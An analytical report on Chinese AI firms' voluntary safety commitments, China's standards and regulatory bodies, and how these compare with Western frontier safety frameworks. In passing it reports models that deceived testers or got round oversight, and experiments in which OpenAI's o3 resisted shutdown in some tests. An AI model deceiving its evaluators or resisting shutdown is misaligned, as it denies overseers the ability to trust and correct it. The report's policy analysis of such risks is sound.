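# Chinese developers' frontier AI safety commitments and their prospects in international standards

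## The organisations and documents involved

Since 2024, Chinese developers of advanced AI have signed two sets of voluntary safety commitments. In May 2024, AI companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) published a domestic set, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the AIIA commitments), in December 2024. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), seventeen Chinese companies signed the AIIA commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

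Neither text is a law or a technical standard. Whether the practice behind them could become a standard, in China or internationally, depends on a few ministries and committees little known outside China, and on what kind of document each can issue.

### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that run on them. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) gives the definition used at the Seoul summit as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of work and whose abilities equal or surpass those of the leading models. Taken literally, this definition sets no threshold for model size, computing power or test scores. A model can therefore drop out of the category because a rival releases a better one, and a company some way behind the leaders can argue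 that its models were never in it. Chinese companies had less room for that argument after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Singer and colleagues take R1 as confirmation that Chinese frontier models had become competitive worldwide.

Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such models, chiefly through weapons misuse, cyberattack or loss of control, where a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. At Seoul, 27 governments agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks", with help in building biological and chemical weapons as the leading example (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). There was less evidence for loss of control. Singer and colleagues (June 2025) point to developers' own reports of models that behaved deceptively or got round oversight, and call the evidence for catastrophic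 risks inconclusive but growing. Chinese policy documents now name these dangers too. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that the core driver of China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content. A Chinese rule about "AI safety" may therefore have little to do with frontier risk.

### Four kinds of rule

Rules for AI developers differ in who writes them and in what happens to a firm that breaks them.

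A voluntary commitment is a public promise that several firms make in the same words, usually at the invitation of a government or an industry body. A firm that breaks it may lose reputation but faces no legal penalty. At the earlier Bletchley summit, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The three firms may have been late rather than refusing access, and Computer Weekly was relaying another outlet's report, but the government had no sanction for either delay or refusal.

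A frontier safety framework is a policy that a developer writes for itself. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the firm must add safeguards or hold back a model. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Seoul signatories promised to produce such frameworks. A framework can be far more specific than a joint promise, but the firm can rewrite it, and unless outsiders have access, only the firm can judge whether it has complied.

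A consensus standard is a document that interested parties agree on under the rules of a recognised standards body. Companies usually do much of the drafting. Such a standard is not legally binding by itself, so a firm that ignores it risks losing a certificate or a contract rather than being fined. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. China also has mandatory national standards (prefix GB), which have legal force, alongside recommended ones (GB/T).

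The state issues regulations, and a firm that breaks one can lose money or access to its market. Under China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, a provider must test its model and submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the public. Elmgren and Guest (2024) judge that the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help build a bioweapon. Their paper, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, surveys the Chinese institutions that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes.

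### How a voluntary standard gains force

A voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid once someone with power over a firm refers to it. The 2023 regulation requires providers to test their models but does not describe the tests. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, described them in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. Providers must therefore run TC260's tests to pass the CAC's review, whatever the document's formal status.

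The arrangement also limits the regulation to what the standard covers. Elmgren and Guest found test procedures in the 2024 document for bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and political content. TC260 only encouraged companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with chemical or biological weapons, and specified no tests for them. A company could therefore complete every test in the document without learning whether its model poses these frontier risks. Voluntary safety practice could become law by this route only if a standard that a regulator refers to includes a test for a frontier risk.

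The regulator and the committee can also write in tandem. The CAC published draft rules for human-like AI companions in December 2025 and final ones in April 2026, while TC260 worked on a mandatory standard to match, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. (SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is a project of the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the European standards bodies.)

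Buyers can put some of the same pressure on developers without any law. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, runs an evaluation platform named Fangsheng, which by March 2024 had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely because a good score helps them win customers. That seems plausible for capability scores, but the incentive is probably weaker for safety. When CAICT and the AIIA ran the first round of their safety benchmark on eight models in early 2024, they published the scores without names, so a buyer would learn a model's safety score only if the developer disclosed it.

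### Who answers to whom in China

| Body | Answers to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Think tank; evaluates models; leads the AIIA |
| AIIA | CAICT, with guidance from MIIT | Industry alliance; published the AIIA commitments |
| MIIT/TC1 | MIIT | Writes sector standards for AI |
| CAC | The Communist Party's cyberspace commission | Regulates AI; reviews generative models before release |
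| Standardization Administration of China (SAC) | State Administration for Market Regulation | Oversees national standards committees; represents China at ISO and IEC |
| TC260 | SAC formally, the CAC in practice | Writes national standards on cybersecurity, including AI |
| TC28/SC42 | SAC | Writes national standards on AI in general |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Unclear; reportedly the state planning agency | Represents China among the world's AI safety institutes |

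The AIIA commitments are linked to the industry ministry, MIIT, whose main business is industrial growth. CAICT is part of the ministry, and its experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's view. The AIIA had more than 500 members in a 2021 count, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. In March 2024, before the Seoul summit, CAICT and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, asked companies for examples of good practice in managing frontier risk, from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to the protection of model weights. Safety is still one of several priorities for the ministry. At the AIIA's plenary meeting in April 2026, a senior MIIT official listed five, with manufacturing as the "main battlefield" and safety governance fourth, as reported in SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602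 to Advance AI Standardization*.

Regulatory power lies with the CAC, China's main online censor and leading AI regulator. It is also the office of a party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which gives it a "quite direct line to real power", according to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* For most of the past five years it used that power to police models' political output. Sheehan thinks its attention has widened over the last two years or so to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. After the second edition of TC260's risk framework appeared in September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the CAC as in no hurry to issue new binding law and content to keep its influence through TC260. The companion rules of April 2026 suggest that this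 restraint had limits.

Accounts of TC260 disagree about its parent body, and each has some basis. Formally, it is a technical committee of the SAC, the national standards body. However, its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC (meeting agenda, SESEC 2026), and Sheehan lists TC260 among the CAC's subordinate organisations. Its secretariat, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, belongs to MIIT. In spring 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. WG9's 89 member organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and Siemens. Since the CAC's reviews already depend on a TC260 document, a frontier-risk test written by TC260 would have the shortest path to legal effect.

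TC28/SC42 covers AI more generally and has done less on the dangers of advanced models. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), TC28/SC42 mirrors the AI subcommittee of the joint committee that ISO and IEC run, and TC260 mirrors the joint committee's security subcommittee. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards bodies that together publish most of the world's formal AI standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also issues technical recommendations on AI.

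In December 2024 MIIT formed its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1. MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024) reports 41 members, including Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime, and a remit that includes large models and AI risk. It was the ministry's first AI standards committee, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). It writes sector standards for the ministry's field, which are separate from the national standards written by the SAC's committees. By April 2026 it had over 1,000 member organisations and 23 published standards, with 261 more under preliminary study or formally proposed, according to its own secretary general.

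The result is a good deal of overlap. TC28/SC42 had worked on AI standards since 2020 and had more than 80 when MIIT/TC1 was starting out, by the rough count in SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. SESEC describes an intensifying "standards race" inside China. There is also some coordination. MIIT, the CAC, the SAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, jointly issued the 2024 plan for AI standards, available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*. For the AIIA commitments, the overlap means that the closest standards committee, MIIT/TC1, is under the same ministry as the AIIA, while the committee whose tests the AI regulator uses is not.

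### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA grew out of China's lack of an AI safety institute in 2024, when the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes for that November. Sheehan writes that foreign contacts told the Chinese side it would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the new body. China eventually brought existing institutions together in an association, which it launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

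The association does much less than the British and American institutes, although its backers present it as China's equivalent. As of mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the UK institute had more than 100 full-time staff and roughly £50 million a year. The association did not then test models itself, although several of its members did. Its legal position is also vague. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has championed it in public, said only that it was "established with government support". Sheehan, who is well placed to hear such things, reports hearsay that it comes under the NDRC.

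None of this gives CnAISDA authority over a standard, but CnAISDA may still matter for the international routes. Its launch document calls for cooperation among standards organisations and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks. Western developers write their frameworks in similar terms.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field usually use "security" for protecting a system and its data from attackers, and "safety" for protecting people from what the system does. Translators have to choose between the two words, and their choices differ. SESEC published two versions of its report on TC260's spring 2026 meetings. *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) has the headline "AI Safety Takes Center Stage", while the web page has "AI Security Takes Center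 Stage". Both versions call WG9 the working group on AI Security, while Sheehan writes "AI Safety/Security". TC260's 2024 test document has "security" in its official English title and "safety" in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

In official use, *anquan* also covers political security. The safety section of FlagEval, an evaluation platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks and also whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP". "Controllable", which frequently appears with *anquan* in party documents, has often meant that China controls the technology, not that people control the machine. An English title containing "AI safety" is therefore only weak evidence that a Chinese document deals with frontier risk, and "security" in the title is no reason to think it doesn't. The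 contents usually make this clear. For example, Elmgren and Guest could tell that "control" in a 2023 CAICT paper on large models meant human control over AI, because the same passage warns of models that surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth.

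## What the Chinese firms promised

The Seoul commitments and the AIIA commitments came out seven months apart and share much of their wording. However, most of the leading Chinese developers signed only the AIIA text, so they have never promised to hold back a dangerous model.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. It lists eight promises under three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models, they are accountable for doing so, and outsiders can see how they do it. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held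 on 10 and 11 February 2025. That gave the original sixteen a little under nine months.

Most of the substance is in the first outcome. A company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it. It explains how it set them, gives specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitors how close its models are to reaching them. A threshold can be based on the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, or where people use the model. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

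The commitments also include a stopping rule. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue to develop and deploy it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Because the promise covers development as well as release, a firm might in principle have to abandon a model it had no plans to sell. When the UK government announced the commitments, it stressed that companies "including from China and the UAE" had accepted this rule. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to have done so at the time.

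Each company writes its own framework and judges its own compliance. If it changes its approach later, it only has to publish the change and explain why. A firm that set its thresholds high enough would never have to stop anything. The main check on this is the duty to explain the thresholds publicly, which has no effect until the firm publishes a framework.

In the remaining promises, on accountability and openness, companies agree to assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they are carrying it out, and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking it. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share such details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate, and these governments may also have a say in the thresholds. A company's home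 government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Zhipu would naturally consult the Chinese government. The British government has no particular claim to see Zhipu's confidential results, although Britain and South Korea hosted the summit where Zhipu made its promise.

Besides the eight promises, the signatories affirmed a list of current good practices. They would red-team their models for severe and novel threats, work towards sharing information, and protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. They would encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They would also research risks to society and use frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges. None of these practices was new in 2024, and the AIIA text resembles this list more than any other part of the Seoul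 text.

### The Chinese names on the Seoul list

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) reports that Zhipu sells language models mainly to businesses and ranked third in that market in China. He also reports that the people behind the Seoul commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not think those companies' absence necessarily meant they were uninterested.

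The British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). MiniMax develops multimodal models and character-based chatbots. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. Read literally, the commitments required both firms to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened three days later.

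The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists twenty signatories as of its latest recorded change. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, gives the same total for September 2025. Three of the twenty are Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei are not on the list. In early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed all three Chinese signatories among the companies without a published framework.

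In its one-sentence summary of the Seoul text, CAICT says the signatories promised to complete specified tests before release, but the text does not specify any tests. CAICT also leaves out the thresholds and the stopping rule, the parts that most distinguish the Seoul commitments from its own.

### The AIIA commitments, clause by clause

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT drafted the AIIA commitments, and seventeen companies endorsed them on 24 December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides an English text. The preamble says that safety supports economic development and that self-discipline is a way to earn the world's trust. The signatories agree to treat the six commitments as a code of conduct and to accept the oversight of "all stakeholders". The commitments set no deadline and do not require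 any firm to publish a framework.

Under Commitment I, which covers organisation, a signatory appoints someone to be responsible for AI safety, sets up specialised teams to assess risk, and manages risk from development through deployment. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines", the nearest thing in the text to a threshold, but the commitments do not define "baseline". CAICT uses the same Chinese word (基线, *jixian*) in at least two ways in its 2026 report. In a passage on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the word accompanies a rule that OpenAI may deploy only models of medium risk or lower. In a passage on choosing and designing models, it means security requirements that a company fixes at the planning stage. A signatory could therefore read its promise as a Seoul-style threshold or as an ordinary security checklist. On either reading, the text specifies no consequence for a model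 that fails to meet the baseline.

In the same commitment, signatories promise to adopt "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects, without specifying what counts as appropriate. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent. The subject matters more for Chinese developers than for most of the Seoul signatories, because several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. CAICT acknowledges in its report that open release makes misuse easier and that simple safeguards on the provider's side hardly work for open models.

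CAICT returned to the subject in July 2025, when it launched an open-source safety initiative at the World AI Conference in Shanghai with partners including the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, the British Standards Institution and Ant Group. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists the initiative's four principles: establish safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, encourage responsible use and promote international collaboration. These principles are hardly more specific about what a developer should do before releasing a model's weights.

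Under Commitment II, specialists red-team a model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priority is the safety and reliability of their general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The focus is mostly on whether a model is dependable enough to use. CAICT has reason to worry about this, since in its own tests language models hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs and multimodal models in more than 30%. The clause does not mention weapons, cyberattack or loss of control, so a developer could keep this promise by testing a model's medical and legal advice without finding out whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Singer writes that both sets of commitments promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. This is true of the Seoul commitments, but the AIIA text sets no such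 aim for its red-teaming.

The two commitments on data and infrastructure are the most concrete in the document. Under Commitment III, companies promise to detect and deal with data poisoning (planting corrupt material in training data), encrypt and control access to operational data, and prevent their models from leaking users' private information or business secrets. Under Commitment IV, they promise to monitor the hardware and software their systems run on, carry out regular penetration tests, and prepare an incident response procedure with clear responsibilities. A company with a competent security department probably does much of this already. Neither commitment mentions model weights, whose theft worried the drafters at Seoul. Theft matters less to a company that gives its weights away, although Baidu, Huawei and others may well have unreleased models to protect.

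In Commitment V, on transparency, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and explain clearly what a model can do, what it is suited to and what its limits are. They also promise to tell the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. A paragraph in the terms of service might be enough to meet this last promise.

In Commitment VI, signatories promise to advance frontier safety research and share their findings. "Frontier" here means new fields of application, with agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) given as examples. The risks to assess include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The last item is the only part of the AIIA text that comes close to addressing loss of control. The companies promise to study the problem, but not to keep a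 model under control or to shelve it.

### Who signed and who did not

The seventeen signatories fall into three rough groups:

- Large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business.
- Younger developers of large language models: 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu.
- Established AI, security and telecoms companies: 360 Security, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

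Some signatories are hard to recognise in AGORA's English copy, which lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax under its Shanghai company name, Xiyu. ByteDance signed through Volcano Engine, so its own name does not appear. This leaves some doubt about whether its promise covers model development elsewhere in the group.

Three Chinese firms signed the Seoul commitments, and all three are among the seventeen that made the domestic promise. The other fourteen, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have made only the domestic promise.

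Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, is the most obvious absentee. Singer names it beside DeepSeek as a company whose reasoning model competed with OpenAI's o1. StepFun, another start-up, is also missing, even though its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a July 2025 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that called for red lines on AI behaviour. Xiaomi, which makes phones and also develops large models, is missing too. By July 2025 the AIIA had gained five more signatories. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists them as the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models. CAICT gave the total as 22 in January 2026, which equals the original seventeen plus these five, so Moonshot, StepFun and Xiaomi had still not joined.

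### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models and systems only | AI models in general, with extra attention to large ones |
| Responsibility within the firm | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised teams |
| Risk management | Across the life cycle | Across the life cycle |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By specialists, before release or update |
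| Thresholds | Required for severe risks, with an explanation and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines, undefined |
| Stopping rule | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Published safety framework | Due by the Paris summit | None |
| Model weights | Protection of unreleased weights | No mention |
| Training data and user data | No mention | Checks for poisoning, encryption, access controls |
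| Infrastructure | Investment in cybersecurity to protect weights | Monitoring, penetration tests, incident response |
| Open-source projects | No mention | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Information for the public | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses | Capabilities, limitations, suitable fields, potential risks |
| AI-generated content | Ways for users to recognise it | No mention |
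| Outside scrutiny | An account of outsiders' role, if any; confidential details for trusted actors | Oversight by "all stakeholders", with no procedure |
| Research | Risks to society | Risks in new applications such as agents and robots |

Singer concludes that Seoul directly inspired the AIIA commitments, and the wording makes this plausible. Both texts, for instance, end their lists of good practice with a promise to develop AI that helps with the great challenges facing the world or society. But the resemblance is strongest in the practices that many companies already followed. Seoul added the thresholds, the stopping rule and the published framework to existing practice, and CAICT adopted none of these, unless the undefined baselines count.

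Singer also argues that Beijing often launches a domestic version of an idea before it joins the international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. On that basis, he hoped in late January 2025 that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did so ten days after his article appeared, but DeepSeek and the large technology companies had not signed by September. Most of the seventeen firms have so far signed the domestic commitments instead of the international ones.

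### Why the AIIA text has no stopping rule

Singer suggests that the reason for the gap may be economic. The Chinese government wants AI to drive growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies in the Covid years, it does not want to appear to be overregulating them again. Red lines could look too restrictive. CAICT's 2026 report gives this explanation some support, as it describes a worldwide shift in attention from broad risks to the safety problems that hold back industry, with more emphasis on realising the technology's value.

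Other facts fit the explanation less well. Zhipu had accepted Seoul's stopping rule in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI accepted it about six weeks after signing the AIIA text. It would be strange for three prominent start-ups to endorse red lines on a list kept by a foreign government if their own government regarded red lines as unwelcome in themselves. CAICT has also raised the subject with developers. After the signing, it asked the companies to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. According to Concordia AI, the request encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which use thresholds. CAICT's 2026 report goes further and advises developers to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, again with OpenAI as the example.

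The economic explanation may account for the collective text, but it doesn't show that Beijing objects to thresholds in general. CAICT appears content for individual companies to set their own limits, though it has not asked the whole industry to promise to obey them.

The mix of signatories may be part of the reason. A text that had to suit a facial-recognition company such as Megvii and a mobile network such as China Mobile was unlikely to focus on the dangers of the most capable models. Yet IBM and Samsung signed the Seoul commitments, and neither is at the front of the field. A company without a frontier model also gives up very little by promising not to release a dangerous one, though it would still have to write a framework. None of these explanations is conclusive, and CAICT could have added thresholds when it revised the text seven months later.

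### The Shanghai text of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, CnAISDA hosted a session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, presented a revised set of commitments at the session with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. CAICT's announcement, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), contains the full text in Chinese and English. Its English title is *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, which uses both "security" and "safety" because *anquan* can mean either. Despite its title, the document is a list of joint promises, not a frontier safety framework of the kind the Seoul signatories had agreed to produce.

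Commitments I to V had only small changes in wording. In a new Commitment VII, on international cooperation, companies promise to take part in global discussions on AI safety, share what they have learned about identifying and preventing risks, and support public education and training.

The most important change is in Commitment VI, which now includes a promise to strengthen the assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI points out that the text does not define these risks. At the same session, Yu warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He heads the institute that drafted the text, so the drafters probably had such weapons in mind. But a company could still read "high-risk scenarios" as fraud or industrial accidents.

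The revision also dropped the signatories' 2024 promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied intelligence. Concordia AI noticed that the new version no longer mentions either technology. The 2025 text is therefore better on misuse than the 2024 text, but it has nothing specific on loss of control. CAICT almost certainly knew about the issue. Its January 2026 report describes experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 out of 100 tests, and it discusses models that deceive their testers. Perhaps the drafters thought the general promise to manage risk already covered such behaviour, or wanted a shorter clause.

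There are still no thresholds beyond the old "baselines", and there is still no stopping rule.

### Whether there was a second round of signatures

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the Shanghai text as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". This suggests that DeepSeek signed in December 2024 but did not join the second round in July 2025, which would be a worrying sign from China's best-known AI company. Alternatively, the Shanghai text may have been only a plan for the AIIA's next steps, with nothing yet for companies to sign.

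CAICT's documents do not support the claim about DeepSeek. According to the CAICT announcement, the members of CnAISDA launched the new text, and no list of companies follows it. Concordia AI's list of CnAISDA's founding members contains universities, research institutes, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, but no AI companies. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the number of companies that have signed the 2024 commitments but, for the 2025 text, records only that CAICT led its release. The Shanghai text does not name DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or any other developer.

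The new text consists of seven commitments in the same form as the six of 2024, and its sponsors undertake to treat them as a code of conduct. The work plan is in the accompanying announcement, where CAICT says it will cooperate with the signatory companies to put the new text into practice through disclosure and testing. No companies had signed the new text, so CAICT presumably meant those that had signed the old one.

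That loose phrase may have contributed to the confusion, and so may a website that CAICT and the AIIA launched at about the same time, which showed the five additional signatories and 43 examples of safety practice. Concordia AI reported both as part of the update, but according to CAICT's report, the site belongs to the 2024 commitments. Eighteen of the 22 signatories disclosed their practices in July 2025, under the six original headings. CAICT does not name the eighteen, so its report does not show whether DeepSeek was among them. Even if DeepSeek declined to disclose its practices, that would not mean it had refused to sign a new promise.

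DeepSeek's supposed absence is therefore not evidence that it had become less committed to safety. A more serious problem is that, by CAICT's own account, no developer has signed the clause on misuse in high-risk scenarios. The commitments that apply to Chinese companies are still the voluntary ones from December 2024.

### The agent commitments and other texts of 2026

The Shanghai text no longer covered agents, but in early February 2026 thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments under the AIIA's leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI mentions the commitments only in passing and does not name the companies or give the clauses, so it is unclear how many of the thirteen had also signed in 2024, and whether they promised to keep agents under human control or only to secure them against attackers.

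The pledge came just as the authorities were becoming concerned about OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands, open files and operate a browser on a user's computer. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of high security risks in some versions, and by mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team had also issued warnings. Concordia AI cites the pledge as evidence that the AIIA was working on agent safety before OpenClaw took off, so the pledge was probably not a reaction to their concern.

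The AIIA responded to OpenClaw with a guide for companies and individuals who provide or use such agents. Its three principles are that an agent's operations should be trustworthy, its permissions controllable and its risks traceable (AIIA, 2026). The guide covers every stage from installation to removal and includes rules for self-inspection. CAICT and Tencent's cloud business were among the main drafters. Most of the risks it addresses concern computer security, such as excessive permissions and poor separation between sessions. Limiting what an agent can do on a machine also offers modest protection against loss of control, but the guide is advisory and has no signatories.

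The China Internet Association, which is separate from the AIIA, also released a self-regulatory pact on AI agents and personal information in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were among the first to sign. With at least 31 signatories, the pact has attracted more companies than either the AIIA's general commitments or its agent pledge. It covers how agents collect, process and use personal data, so the number of companies that sign a Chinese "agent" pledge doesn't show how many have made commitments on frontier risk.

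## How the commitments compare with Western frontier safety frameworks

The companies that signed the AIIA commitments promised to test their models before release, but the commitments don't specify what a company must do if the results are bad. A frontier safety framework consists largely of such requirements, which the developer sets well before a launch.

Twelve companies, none of them Chinese, had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so "Western" is only a rough label, but the best-known frameworks are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in its second version and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)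 reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. In November the company was considering a further revision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

### How a framework works

A framework starts with a threat model, a plausible route from what an AI model can do to a catastrophe. METR found three threat models in most frameworks: help with biological weapons, automated cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The choice of threat models matters because a developer is unlikely to test for a danger it has not listed.

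For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold. OpenAI has two for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment.

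Anthropic also separates known weapons from novel ones. A model crosses the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It crosses the upper one if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by whether a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. All these thresholds are descriptions rather than test scores, so each company has to judge whether its test results amount to "meaningful" or "significant" help.

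A developer can test a model by asking it expert-level questions or by running an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. METR reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a combination of uplift trials, automated tasks on acquiring pathogens, and an open-source benchmark of biology questions. Testers also have to elicit the model's best performance, because a badly prompted model looks safer than it is. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy's version history that some of its tests in the first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

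The results determine which safeguards the model needs. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the product. Anthropic, for instance, runs classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for weapons content, and exempts only trusted users. Other safeguards protect the model weights, since a thief who had the weights could run the model without any classifier.

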